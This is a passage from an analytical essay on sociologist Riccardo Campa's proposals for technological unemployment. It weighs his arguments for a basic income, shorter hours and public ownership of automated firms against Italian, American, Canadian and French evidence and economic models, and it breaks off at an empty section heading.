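# Riccardo Campa's policy proposals for technological unemployment

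## Why does Campa think automation could leave people without work?

Riccardo Campa is an Italian sociologist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków who writes about automation and the future of work. He is also a transhumanist, someone who favours using technology to go beyond present human limits. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may eventually remove most paid work. In his view, governments should then keep the machines and share out what they produce, mainly through shorter working hours and a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement). His proposals depend on the claim that machines can destroy jobs faster than an economy creates new ones, which mainstream economists have mostly rejected.

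Campa saw automation put people out of work when he was a teenager. He studied electronics before turning to social science, and in the 1980s he worked summers in a factory to pay for his studies. In *Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?*, Campa (2018) recalls that when he was sixteen, the firm brought in a computerised scale to do his whole team's work. He overheard the boss say that the firm had not yet found anyone who could supervise it, read the manual during the meal break, and got the job. The firm fired his teammates, and some of them were out of work for a long time. Campa adds that it would have made no difference if they had all read the manual, because the scale needed only one supervisor.

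Economists have no trouble believing that story. They disagree with Campa about what usually happens to the teammates afterwards.

### Compensation theory and the Luddite fallacy

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs when labour-saving technology removes work faster than new work appears. John Maynard Keynes made the term famous in 1930 and thought the condition was temporary. In *Technological Unemployment*, a history of the idea, Campa (2018) points out that a machine can eliminate one person's job, or the jobs in a factory or even a whole sector. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. But the farm workers' descendants moved into factories and then into services, and Campa accepts that no permanent, worldwide unemployment has followed so far.

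Compensation theory is the view that jobs lost to machines return elsewhere in the economy. Building the new machines takes workers. Cheaper production also lowers prices, so people buy more and firms hire to meet the demand. The owners spend their extra profits on goods that other people make. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, held a version of this view until 1821, when he announced that he now thought machinery often harmed workers.

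The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell later rebuilt the theory around wages. Suppose $A$ labourers work $B$ acres, with $m$ acres under an old method of farming and $n$ under a new one. An acre yields $f(x)$ with $x$ labourers on it under the old method, and $\varphi(y)$ with $y$ labourers under the new. Wicksell looked for the largest total output, $mf(x) + n\varphi(y)$, given that $m + n = B$ and $mx + ny = A$. The answer is

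$$f'(x) = \varphi'(y), \qquad f(x) - xf'(x) = \varphi(y) - y\varphi'(y).$$

The first equation means that one more labourer adds the same output under either method, so wages are equal under both. The second means that rent per acre is also equal. Workers who lose their jobs to the new method move to land still farmed the old way, and wages fall until farmers there will hire them. On this account, lasting unemployment is caused by whatever stops wages from falling, such as a legal minimum wage, and not by the machines.

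Campa does not dispute the algebra showing that everyone can find work at some wage, but he objects that this wage may be too low to live on. He argues that a laissez-faire economy produces technological unemployment if wages are protected, and what he calls "technological impoverishment" if they are allowed to fall. This is a better argument than one about joblessness alone because it works within the theory's own assumptions. It is also harder to refute, since both high unemployment and full employment at poor pay would count in its favour, so any test has to look at wages as well as jobs.

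Economists call the belief that new technology permanently lowers total employment the Luddite fallacy, after the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the usual argument against it in 2003. Productivity has been rising for two centuries, so if the belief were true, nobody would have a job by now. Campa (2014), in *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, replies that this argument is inductive, so two centuries without catastrophe give some support to the conclusion that none will come but do not prove it.

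Past recoveries in employment do not guarantee another one, but the same objection applies to any forecast from experience, so Campa needs a reason to expect the pattern to break. One of his reasons is that the earlier recoveries did not happen under free markets alone. Governments shortened the working day, paid unemployment benefits, retrained people and created public jobs, and mass emigration reduced the number of unemployed workers in some countries. He thinks globalisation has weakened these remedies, because a country that cuts working hours alone becomes less competitive. He also follows the economist Paul Krugman in arguing that AI affects educated workers too, so more schooling, which helped in earlier transitions, may not help this time.

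In *Disoccupazione tecnologica*, an essay on Karl Marx, Campa (2017) grants that the history of the idea of technological unemployment includes many false alarms. But he objects that optimistic histories, such as one by the consultancy McKinsey, list the new industries that took in displaced workers and leave out what those workers suffered before they found new work.

### The Italian census figures

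Campa's main empirical case is Italy, which in the early 2000s ranked second in Europe and fourth in the world for robot density. In *Workers and Automata*, Campa (2014) compared successive censuses of industry and services by ISTAT, the national statistics institute.

Manufacturing employment grew until 1981 and then fell markedly over the next twenty years. Campa points out that output rose noticeably in both the 1980s and the 1990s, so industry was not shrinking and fewer people were making more goods. About a million blue-collar jobs disappeared between 2001 and 2011, but he acknowledges that this decade is harder to interpret because the financial crisis cut both output and jobs after 2008.

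He then looked for the displaced workers in the industries that make and repair machines. The number of firms making computers and other electronics rose, but their workforce shrank significantly. Computer repair lost both firms and workers. Only machinery manufacturing gained workers, adding 6,150, or about six for every thousand jobs lost.

Campa draws on Luciano Gallino, an Italian sociologist of work and industry. Gallino argued that firms can use technology either to produce more with the same staff or to produce the same amount with fewer people. They can do the first while markets grow, but they cut staff once growth stops. In the past, some of the people who lost their jobs could find work building the machines that had displaced them. Fewer can do so under what Gallino called "recursive automation", in which machines make the machines. By his figures, Italy's national output doubled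 in thirty years, while the number of workers rose by 2.1%, or 400,000, and the population grew by more than six million.

Recursive automation is the most interesting idea in Campa's diagnosis because it explains how automation could affect employment differently than it did in the past. But it rules out only one of the sources of new work in compensation theory, which is making the machines. Even if robots build every robot, lower prices and higher profits can still create work in restaurants or hospitals. To rule that out, Campa also needs markets to be saturated and services to be automating as fast as factories. He gives no employment figures for services, only forecasts and examples, such as robots near Vietri, on the coast south of Naples, that copied the uneven brushwork of master potters.

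The figure of 6,150 jobs has the same limitation. It shows that machine-building did not make up for the million lost jobs, but the same censuses show that the total number of workers in Italy grew from 1981 to 2001 and again in the following decade. Other sectors were hiring, though perhaps not the same people, and perhaps at lower pay. Campa also does not separate the effect of robots from other possible causes. He observes that automation spread while factory employment fell, but does not check whether the industries or towns that bought more robots lost more jobs. Over the same years, Italy bought more from China and Eastern Europe, and Italian firms moved production abroad, which Campa mentions.

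Campa acknowledges that correlation does not establish cause, and claims only that automation is "at least" a "contributory cause" of Italian unemployment. He also accepts that the current problems may be temporary, and that jobs nobody can yet imagine may resolve them. His cautious claim is quite possibly true, but it leaves open whether automation accounts for most of the million lost jobs or a small fraction of them.

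### What later Italian studies found

Two later studies make the comparison that Campa's figures lack. In *Robots and employment*, a Bank of Italy paper, Dottori (2020) followed 784 local labour markets from 1991 to 2016. He measured each area's exposure to robots by weighting the growth of robots in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs at the start, so a town full of car workers counts as highly exposed. A booming firm may buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any harm. Dottori therefore predicted Italian robot use from robot growth in the same industries in eight other European countries. He also controlled for trade with China and Eastern Europe and for the spread of computers.

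He found no harm to total employment. The estimate for manufacturing alone was negative, but it was only weakly statistically significant, and in several versions it was not significant at all. If that estimate is right, robots caused about 17% of the fall in manufacturing employment over the 25 years, which would make them a contributory cause in exactly Campa's sense, though a fairly small one.

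Dottori also tracked individual careers, and the results don't fit the story of the scale. People who already had manufacturing jobs in heavily robotised industries were not, on average, worse off. Over 23 years, a worker three quarters of the way up the scale of exposure worked 93 days more than one a quarter of the way up. Their average wages did not differ significantly, so these results don't show general "technological impoverishment" either, although the youngest workers did worse on pay. Those who left their first employer and moved into services lost some working days.

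New workers bore more of the adjustment. The share of new workers who took jobs in manufacturing fell from 24.1% to 16.2% between 1993 and 2016, and Dottori attributes about a fifth of that fall to robots. He warns that the results may not hold in the future if robots spread faster or work differently.

Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2024), in *What workers and robots do*, studied which jobs gained and which lost in 385 Italian labour markets from 2011 to 2018. They matched occupations to the tasks that robots perform, pairing welders with welding robots, for example. Earlier researchers had treated everyone in an industry as equally exposed, so an accountant at a car plant counted the same as a welder. To isolate the effect of the technology, Caselli and colleagues used robot growth in Japan, South Korea and the United States.

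Again they found no significant effect on overall employment or unemployment rates, but the mix of jobs changed. Where robot adoption grew by one percentage point more, the share of working-age people in jobs that strain the torso, such as portering, fell by 0.83 points relative to other areas. The share working as robot operators, a group that includes people who design, install and maintain the machines, rose by 0.32 points.

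This is a problem for Campa's use of recursive automation, because robots did create new work looking after robots, at least up to 2018. It does not refute Gallino, whose point was about manufacturing the machines, and it does not show that any porter became an operator. It is also compatible with Campa's factory example, where the scale created one good job and removed several worse ones. But neither study supports inferring from that example that automation reduces the total number of jobs.

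However, both studies compare places with one another, so they would not show a loss that affected every part of Italy equally. Caselli and colleagues note that their method cannot by itself give national totals.

### AI and young workers since 2022

Campa most fears software that does the work of journalists, lawyers and teachers, so industrial robots are an imperfect test of his concern. Evidence about such software began to accumulate only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026.

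Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% from November 2022. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of general job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment for young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

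None of this so far supports Campa's prediction of mass unemployment. It gives more support to his worry about who loses, although firms are mostly not firing people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. The Bank of Canada similarly reports that the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019 because unemployed people find jobs there less easily, while the rate at which workers lose or leave jobs has stayed about the same as elsewhere. Dottori's findings on newcomers to Italian manufacturing also fit this pattern. The typical loser may be an applicant who is never hired rather than a worker dismissed when a machine arrives. These losses are easy to miss because firms don't announce the jobs they decide not to fill.

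American pay figures do not yet show "technological impoverishment". Firms have adjusted the number of people they employ rather than base salaries.

Whether AI caused the gap is a separate question. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists attributed the first version of the result to rising interest rates. That explanation now looks weak, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains after controlling for them. The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so it is not limited to programmers, whose work is perhaps the closest current example of recursive automation. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI.

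Canadian figures are another reason for caution. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the trends they describe began before generative AI. They could not separate AI's effect on the more recent trends from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

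In France, Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France drew on a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Their forecast carries some weight because they do the hiring, but it could be wrong. The French Treasury, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), concluded that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

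These studies bear most directly on Campa's claim that education will not protect people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind that schools and textbooks teach, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on know-how from practice. This is close to what Campa predicted. But the gap shrinks once they control for the level of education in each occupation, and they suggest two possible explanations. Something other than AI may be hurting jobs that require a degree, or AI may be hurting them because it has learned what a degree teaches. Only the second explanation would support Campa's claim, and the payroll data are not yet enough to tell which is right.

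## What does he propose on basic income and working hours?

If more education will not protect people from automation, governments need another remedy, and Campa proposes a basic income. He makes the case in *Automation, Education, Unemployment* (Campa, 2017) by criticising a 2013 report from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Its analysts expected new technologies to be worth between $14 trillion and $33 trillion a year by 2025. They accepted that some workers would lose their jobs and recommended more teaching of mathematics, science and engineering.

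Campa points out that the same report forecast the automation of knowledge work. The analysts estimated that by 2025 this could add as much output as 75 to 90 million full-time workers in advanced economies. Knowledge workers there had already studied, as McKinsey advised, but they earned about $60,000 a year, which gave firms a strong reason to replace them.

This is a good objection to McKinsey's remedy, but it doesn't show that mass unemployment will follow. The estimate was of extra output, which firms can also get by making their existing staff more productive. Campa imagined a society that had automated most manual and knowledge work by 2025, but this did not happen.

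### Paying people to consume

Campa calls his preferred future the "planned end of work", in which governments keep automating and distribute the proceeds so that nobody has to work to live. He admits the phrase is an exaggeration. Salaried jobs would gradually disappear, but most people would still work for extra money, for instance by running small businesses.

His main economic argument is that workers are also consumers. If wages shrink or disappear, firms will struggle to sell what their machines make. Campa therefore thinks a basic income is probably the only response to automation that would save capitalism from a possible collapse.

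The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, reject this kind of argument. The people who buy the output need not be wage earners, because owners can spend their profits and firms can buy from one another to build more machines. Campa partly concedes this when he notes that firms can export their goods while people at home suffer. He then relies on a political argument, that people who lose out can still vote to change the system. This argument is stronger, because an economy could keep running with most of its people destitute. The reason to pay them is that destitution is terrible and voters are unlikely to tolerate it.

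Campa also expects a basic income to weaken employers' hold over their staff, because people with a second income are harder to blackmail or exploit. Korinek and Juelfs describe how this could work. When people have other income, some work less, which makes labour scarcer and raises wages. In *Reddito di base tra crisi del lavoro salariato*, the sociologist Chicchi (2025) makes reducing workers' "blackmailability" central to the case for a basic income, while Campa treats it as a likely side effect.

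This effect depends on the size of the payment, because workers usually can't quit a bad job if the payment covers only half their rent. The threat to quit also works only while employers need people, so a basic income would strengthen workers' bargaining power least in the fully automated economy that Campa has in mind.

### Work, school and civic service

Campa argues that people would go on working because they want more money and higher status, and because work lets them make friends, learn things and gain power over others. He thinks many would turn their hobbies into businesses. People still pay to watch a human drummer, who makes mistakes, even though a drum machine keeps better time. He also expects demand for human carers, since many people with psychological problems need a relationship that a robot cannot provide.

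Campa thinks schools should prepare people for this. He would keep mathematics and science, because citizens need to understand the machines that support them, but would give more room to the arts, philosophy, critical thinking and training in social work.

Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs "nostalgic" and say that they survive only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer the humans, and have enough money to pay them. A basic income helps customers pay. Campa's drummer easily meets the other two conditions because the audience came to see a person, but a counsellor who works by text message may not, since clients might be unable to tell that they are writing to a human.

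Campa is more concerned about how people would use their free time. He recalls the nineteenth-century Italian writer Ippolito Nievo, who imagined robots doing all the work while people took narcotics and had sex with beautiful machines. Campa does not object to pleasure, but he worries that a purely hedonistic society could not defend itself. He suggests permanent civil and military education for a few hours a week, on the Swiss model, and says that some countries might add compulsory service helping people in difficulty.

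In *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, Campa had suggested compulsory service for a different reason. He assumed that a few people would still have to supervise the machines, and asked why they should work when nobody else had to. Governments could pay these "irreplaceable" workers a salary on top of the basic income, or divide their tasks among all citizens, who would each work a few hours a week.

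The extra salary looks like the better option. Someone conscripted for one morning a week would be poorly suited to supervising a surgical robot. Compulsion is also hard to reconcile with an unconditional income. If people who refuse to serve lose the payment, it has a work requirement, and if they keep it, the state needs some other penalty. Campa does not say which he would choose.

### The Finnish trial

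Campa argued in 2017 that the plan was plausible because governments in Finland, Switzerland, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom were already moving towards it. The British step was only a parliamentary motion asking the government to commission research, and Swiss voters had rejected a basic income by more than three to one in June 2016. Finland was his best example. He reported that 2,000 citizens would receive €560 a month, and that the country would extend the payment to everyone if the trial worked.

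The actual trial was narrower than this suggests. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, randomly selected 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving its unemployment benefits in November 2016. It paid them €560 a month, tax-free, throughout 2017 and 2018, and they kept the full amount if they found work. The Finnish research institute VATT points out that compulsory participation makes the results more reliable than those of trials with volunteers. According to Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*, the aims were to simplify social security and to learn how financial incentives affect whether people accept jobs; they did not include preparing for mass automation.

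The final results showed a small effect on employment, with recipients working six days more on average than the control group over a one-year assessment period, according to *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*. There had been no difference in the first year, according to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*. The later difference is hard to interpret because in 2018 the government introduced an "activation model" that tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits. The effect on wellbeing was clearer. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than the control group, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020).

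Finland did not extend the payment to everyone. The results are mildly encouraging for Campa, since the money did not discourage people from working. But the participants were unemployed at the start, so the trial could not show whether people with jobs would quit. Nobody paid higher taxes to fund the trial either, and a national scheme would need a lot of money.

### The Italian benefit and the cost of a real basic income

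Campa uses the term *reddito di cittadinanza* ("citizen's income"), which appears in the subtitle of his 2017 book *La società degli automi*. His proposal is easy to confuse with an Italian benefit of the same name, introduced in 2019 by a government that included the Five Star Movement, a party he had cited as a supporter of basic income. The benefit went only to poor households and shrank as they earned more, and adults who could work generally had to look for a job or accept training. A single person could receive up to €780 a month, including help with rent. Giorgia Meloni's government abolished it at the end of 2023. Because it was a conventional minimum-income scheme, its successes or failures are poor evidence about an unconditional payment.

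Campa's articles of 2014 and 2017 set no payment level and no budget, so any estimate of the cost has to start from an assumption. Italy has about 50 million adults. At the Finnish rate, the gross cost would be

$$€560 \times 12 \times 50\text{ million} = €336\text{ billion a year}.$$

Italy's gross domestic product (GDP) was about €2.2 trillion in 2024, so this is about 15% of GDP, or roughly what the country already spends on public pensions.

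The net cost would be lower because the government could count the payment towards existing pensions and benefits, and a well-paid worker who received €6,720 a year and paid €6,720 more in tax would cost it nothing. But the planned end of work requires a payment that people can live on, and few could live on €560 a month. At €1,000 a month, the gross cost would be €600 billion, or about 27% of GDP. Campa discusses raising the money through taxes or public ownership of automated firms, but he gives no figure, so it is hard to judge whether either would be enough.

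Korinek and Juelfs suggest phasing the payment in. They think existing benefits currently do more for the poor than a basic income would, because those benefits go to the people who need them most. They would therefore start with a small basic income and tie it to the part of national income that does not come from labour. If machines replace workers, that part grows and so does the payment. If the jobs don't disappear, the country has not committed itself to a huge expense. Given how little job loss there has been so far, this seems a better plan than introducing a full basic income now.

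### Shorter hours at the same pay

Campa also wants governments to resume the cuts in working hours that helped to limit unemployment in the past, without reducing anyone's pay. He quotes Luciano Gallino's estimate that people worked about 3,000 hours a year at the start of the twentieth century, 2,500 in the middle and 1,600 to 1,700 by the end.

Campa also argues that long working hours are less natural than they seem. Citing the sociologist Juliet Schor, he notes that servile labourers in fourteenth-century England worked about 175 days a year, and he sees no reason for a rich society to work more than that. The comparison somewhat understates medieval work, because people spent many of their other days on unpaid work at home.

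Some simple algebra shows why employers resist. Suppose a firm makes $Y$ units a week, each worker puts in $h$ hours and makes $p$ units an hour, and the weekly wage is $W$. Then

$$\text{workers needed} = \frac{Y}{ph}, \qquad \text{labour cost per unit} = \frac{W}{ph}.$$

The number of workers needed and the wage cost per unit both have $ph$ in the denominator, so they rise together. If the week falls from 40 hours to 32 and nothing else changes, the firm needs 25% more workers and each unit costs 25% more in wages. If new machines also raise hourly output by 25%, neither figure changes, and the workers have taken the gain as free time. But a foreign rival that buys the same machines, pays the same weekly wage and keeps the 40-hour week has labour costs 20% lower.

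This is why Campa, in his article on Italy, calls cutting hours "suicidal" unless all nations do it. Yet he ends the same article by saying that Italy must be ready to bring the policy back, and quotes the slogan "Working less means work for all". He comes closest to reconciling these positions when he argues that expensive labour encourages firms to automate, which makes the economy more competitive. That may be true, but if firms respond to shorter hours by buying robots, the policy will not provide work for all, and people will need the basic income instead.

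*Technological Growth and Unemployment* gives a better answer, which is that firms can threaten to relocate because they employ thousands of people. Once they employ almost nobody, Campa argues, the threat loses its force, and an advanced country could partly withdraw from world trade while it shared out work and profits. The two statements are compatible if cutting hours unilaterally is suicidal now and becomes safe later. But by then there may be little work left to share. Campa cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that the working day would have to fall to practically zero to keep everyone usefully employed. Shorter hours would help most during the transition, when firms still employ many people and can still leave.

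"Suicidal" is probably too strong even for the transition. France cut its legal working week from 39 hours to 35 around the year 2000 without waiting for its neighbours, although it reduced employers' payroll charges to soften the cost. *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies* (D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research on shorter hours. Some researchers had found that shorter hours created jobs and others found weak or insignificant effects, but none found that they reduced employment.

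### How the policies compare

D'Alessandro and colleagues also compared Campa's two policies with a job guarantee, under which the government employs anyone who wants work. They simulated the French economy under rapid labour-saving innovation and added each policy in turn.

The job guarantee was effective against unemployment, and the basic income reduced inequality significantly and unemployment moderately, but both increased the government's deficit. Shorter hours at equal pay reduced inequality and the deficit, and raised wages' share of national income. Combinations of the policies did better than single ones, which supports Campa's decision to pair a basic income with shorter hours. The results also suggest that he may have the emphasis wrong, since he writes much more about the basic income than about shorter hours.

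These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions that spending determines how much the economy produces and that the economy has no natural tendency to return to full employment. Campa would accept both. An economist who believes in compensation theory would reject the second, and so would have little reason to trust the ranking.

Korinek and Juelfs ask a different question: if machines make labour less valuable, who should stop working first? They imagine a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing and can assign work and income freely. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, $\bar c$, of which $c_0$ is the minimum for survival. A person with productivity $w$ should work only if

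$$w > \frac{v'(1)}{u'(\bar c - c_0)\,F_\ell}.$$

$v'(1)$ is the value of the first bit of leisure a person gives up, $u'(\bar c - c_0)$ is the value of a little more consumption, and $F_\ell$ is the output from a little more labour. As machines make society richer, extra consumption matters less, so the threshold rises. The least productive workers fall below it first and stop working, because their leisure is worth as much as anyone else's and society loses the least output when they take it.

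On this view, an equal cut in everyone's hours is inefficient because it takes as much time from surgeons as from people whose work a machine could do almost as well. In the model, everyone's hours fall as output grows, but some people stop working much sooner than others. A basic income would produce roughly this pattern without a planner, since people with low wages give up the least money by quitting. A government, unlike the model's planner, can't order surgeons to work for the same consumption as everyone else, so they would still need a reason to stay, which is another argument for Campa's extra salary.

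### Would people lose their sense of purpose?

Both of Campa's 2014 articles appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In the issue's introduction, *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*, Hughes (2014) reports that three other contributors, Gary Marchant, Yvonne Stevens and James Hennessy, argued that a basic income would have a "corrosive effect on the social fabric" and would not meet people's need for a meaningful purpose. They cited past welfare programmes, which they believed had weakened the work ethic, isolated recipients and bred resentment among taxpayers. They were surveying policy options, not replying to Campa.

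Campa's texts suggest a reply to the point about resentment. Those programmes taxed a working majority to pay a minority who did not work. A basic income goes to everyone, and in Campa's scenario the people who still work earn more than the rest. This reply is reasonable for a fully automated society, but less so for the decades before it, when people with jobs would still provide most of the funding.

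Campa would say that people with a basic income can still work even though they no longer need to, so anyone who finds meaning in a job can keep it or invent another. Korinek and Juelfs reach a similar conclusion. When they add the non-financial benefits of work to their model, the planner never stops a person from working if those benefits are large enough, even if the work produces nothing. They also cite evidence that unemployment makes people miserable while retirement, on average, makes them happier. Campa describes his plan as early retirement for the whole human race. The comparison is useful because retired people have no job either, but others think they have earned their rest.

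Campa's reply assumes that most people with money and a good education will find something worthwhile to replace their jobs by themselves. Many could, but some depend on an employer to get them out of the house and among other people, and may not realise it until the job has gone. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind found that the relationship between work and meaning varies greatly from person to person. He argues that the choice between a basic income and a job guarantee depends heavily on what policymakers assume about that relationship. For people who can't replace their jobs on their own, a voluntary offer of public work alongside the basic income would probably be more useful than a few compulsory hours a week.

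## Should the gains be shared through taxes or through ownership?

Campa considers two ways to fund a basic income from automated firms. The government can tax their profits, or the public can own them. He compares the two in *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, where he describes four directions an industrial country could take.

| Scenario | Technology | Political and economic system | Who steers technology | Who shares out income |
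|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned end of work | Grows | Unchanged | The market | The market |
| Planned end of robots | Declines | Radically changed | The government | The government |
| Unplanned end of robots | Declines | Unchanged | Nobody | The market or the government |
| Planned end of work | Grows | Radically changed | The government | The government |

Campa calls support for technological growth "growthism" and opposition to it "degrowthism". In his "planned end of robots" scenario, a degrowthist government bans AI, a policy he considers unworkable. In the "unplanned end of robots", which nobody wants, bad policy ruins a country's industry. Campa thought European austerity was already doing this to Italy.

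Campa takes his scenario of an unplanned end of work from Hans Moravec, who pointed out in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that service workers depend on customers who earn their money in industries such as farming and manufacturing. As robots replace those customers, less money reaches the service workers. Only the owners of the robots still have plenty to spend. The economy comes to resemble feudal society, with robots in place of serfs and most other people scraping a living by serving the owners or one another. Moravec expected voters to reject this.

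### Moravec's two routes

Moravec described two things voters could do instead. The first came from James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s, Albus suggested giving all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and those who squandered their stock could work for others. The second was to tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

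Moravec did not choose between taxes and ownership, but Campa thinks the choice matters. Under the tax plan, voters decide how much everyone gets. Under Albus's share ownership plan, incomes depend on how well the companies do, so people would care more about electing good managers than good members of parliament. Campa considers share ownership more socialist than the tax plan, even though it keeps competition and markets. In 2017, he wrote that making everyone a capitalist differs only in name from making everyone a socialist.

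Sharing the gains through ownership differs in substance from sharing them through taxes if people can sell their shares. In 1992, the Russian government began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state firms. Many people quickly sold theirs, and a small number of owners ended up with much of Russian industry. Albus's trusts would need a rule against selling and a way to provide for children born after the first distribution. A permanent public fund that pays dividends but keeps the shares would solve both problems.

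Ownership may also affect how people feel about the money. The Italian economist Fabio D'Orlando, who cites Campa's work, argues that unemployed people on a basic income would envy both those with jobs and those who own the robots. Shared ownership would reduce envy of the robots' owners, at least if people felt that a stake in a national fund was really theirs.

### How taxation could fail

Campa worries that a country that lives on robot taxes could bankrupt the firms that pay them. Once robots do the work, nearly everyone depends on the revenue and can vote on the tax rate. They may set it too high for firms to survive against competitors elsewhere. If voters don't support public ownership, the government may be unable to buy the failing firms. If it doesn't control its central bank either, it has to borrow from investors as a private company would, just as its revenue collapses. The government's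 attempt to share the wealth then leads to the unplanned end of robots.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that voters would set the tax rate too high. People who depend entirely on robot firms for their income also have a strong reason to keep those firms in business. Danes and Swedes vote for some of the highest taxes in the world, yet their governments tax company profits at rates close to the European average.

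Campa's argument about rescues is stronger, though rescues don't require public ownership of industry. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 without nationalising the rest of the car industry or the central bank, but it could borrow cheaply in its own currency. Greece, which used the euro, had to accept harsh conditions for its emergency loans a year later. Italy also uses the euro, so Campa's warning applies to it more than to the United States.

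Campa would give the state control of credit through a national bank and ownership of the factories. His test for a true "system change", taken from Marx and Engels's *Communist Manifesto*, requires both. By this test, the European Union and the United States would have changed systems only if they had nationalised their central banks and all citizens owned the robotised industries.

This test doesn't fit his own proposals very well. The planned end of work is supposed to require a radical change of system, but Albus's plan covers only the factories. Campa notices that Moravec says nothing about banks, but doesn't say how to fill the gap. Taxing private firms meets neither condition. Yet Campa describes taxation as a possible path to deindustrialisation and then, at the end of the same article, presents it as one of two "possible faces" of his utopia. He calls this face social democratic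 and the share-owning one "socialist-capitalist". By 2017, he recommends the "social-democratic" basic income as probably the only way to save capitalism, which is odd if the plan requires a change of system.

The two positions fit together if taxation comes first and ownership later. Campa calls citizens' ownership of shares "the final stage" and expects societies to try shorter hours before they reach it. But he never sets out this sequence as a plan or says when a country should move from taxation to ownership.

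### What ownership protects against

If robot firms in a country with 1,000 citizens make €20 million in profit a year, a 50% tax raises €10 million, or €10,000 for each citizen. If the citizens own half the shares instead, and the firms pay out all their profits, each citizen also gets €10,000.

Now suppose voters raise the tax to 80%. Each citizen gets €16,000 if every firm stays. But if firms earning 60% of the profits move abroad, only €8 million is left to tax, and each citizen gets €6,400. More generally, if $t$ is the tax rate, $\Pi$ is total profit, $N$ is the number of citizens and $x$ is the fraction of profit that leaves, then

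$$\text{income per citizen} = \frac{t\,\Pi\,(1-x)}{N}.$$

Raising the rate from 50% to 80% pays off only if $0.8(1-x) > 0.5$, which means that less than 37.5% of profits can leave.

Citizens who own half of a firm's shares can vote against moving it abroad. If the firm moves anyway, they still receive half its profits, minus any extra tax the new host country charges. Under this arrangement, they also can't vote themselves an 80% tax, though they could make a similar mistake by demanding large dividends while the robots wear out.

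Ownership does not protect people from a fall in profits. If profits drop by 60% because a foreign rival builds better robots, the half-share pays each person €4,000, the same as a 50% tax would. A public fund could spread the risk by buying shares in many countries, as Norway's does, but it would then have little control over any one company.

The example also assumes that citizens get their shares for free. If investors value the firms at 20 times their yearly profit, half the shares cost €200 million. A government that borrows this at 4% pays €8 million a year in interest, which leaves €2 million, or €2,000 per citizen. So most of the gain comes from taking the shares without paying for them. For the existing owners, losing half their shares this way is much like a permanent 50% tax on profits. Campa leaves open whether the state would compensate them.

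### Semi-autarky

Firms could respond to redistribution, as to shorter hours, by threatening to leave the country. National governments used to settle such conflicts, but the world economy has no government. Campa therefore thinks countries may have to turn to semi-autarky, a partial withdrawal from world trade and capital markets. He recommends this only for advanced countries with enough energy, scientists and research institutions. The withdrawal would be temporary, because borders could reopen once most countries had adopted similar policies.

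Campa's argument that firms can no longer threaten a country once they employ almost nobody is only partly right. Moravec noted that poorer countries could attract robot industries with lower taxes, since the firms would no longer need a trained population. A firm without workers is easier to move, and when it leaves, the country loses the revenue that everyone lives on. Moravec's model of a leisured society was the Gulf oil states, which don't have this problem because their oil fields can't move.

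Semi-autarky would be especially costly for a country that imports its AI. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the most advanced ones are made by a Taiwanese company, which relies on Dutch machines. Even the United States does not have the whole supply chain. Italy has good scientists, but it imports most of its energy and relies heavily on foreign chips and AI models. To pay for these imports, it would have to keep exporting, and its exporters would face the same foreign competition as before.

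A narrower policy might achieve much of what Campa wants. Firms that leave Italy still want Italian customers, so the government can tax their sales in Italy. Since 2020, it has taxed the digital revenues of large technology companies at 3%. Governments can also cooperate on tax without first closing their borders, as more than 130 countries did in 2021 when they agreed on a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals. But that rate is far below what a basic income would need, and in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules, so Campa's pessimism about global regulation has some basis.

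### Lost wages and lost support

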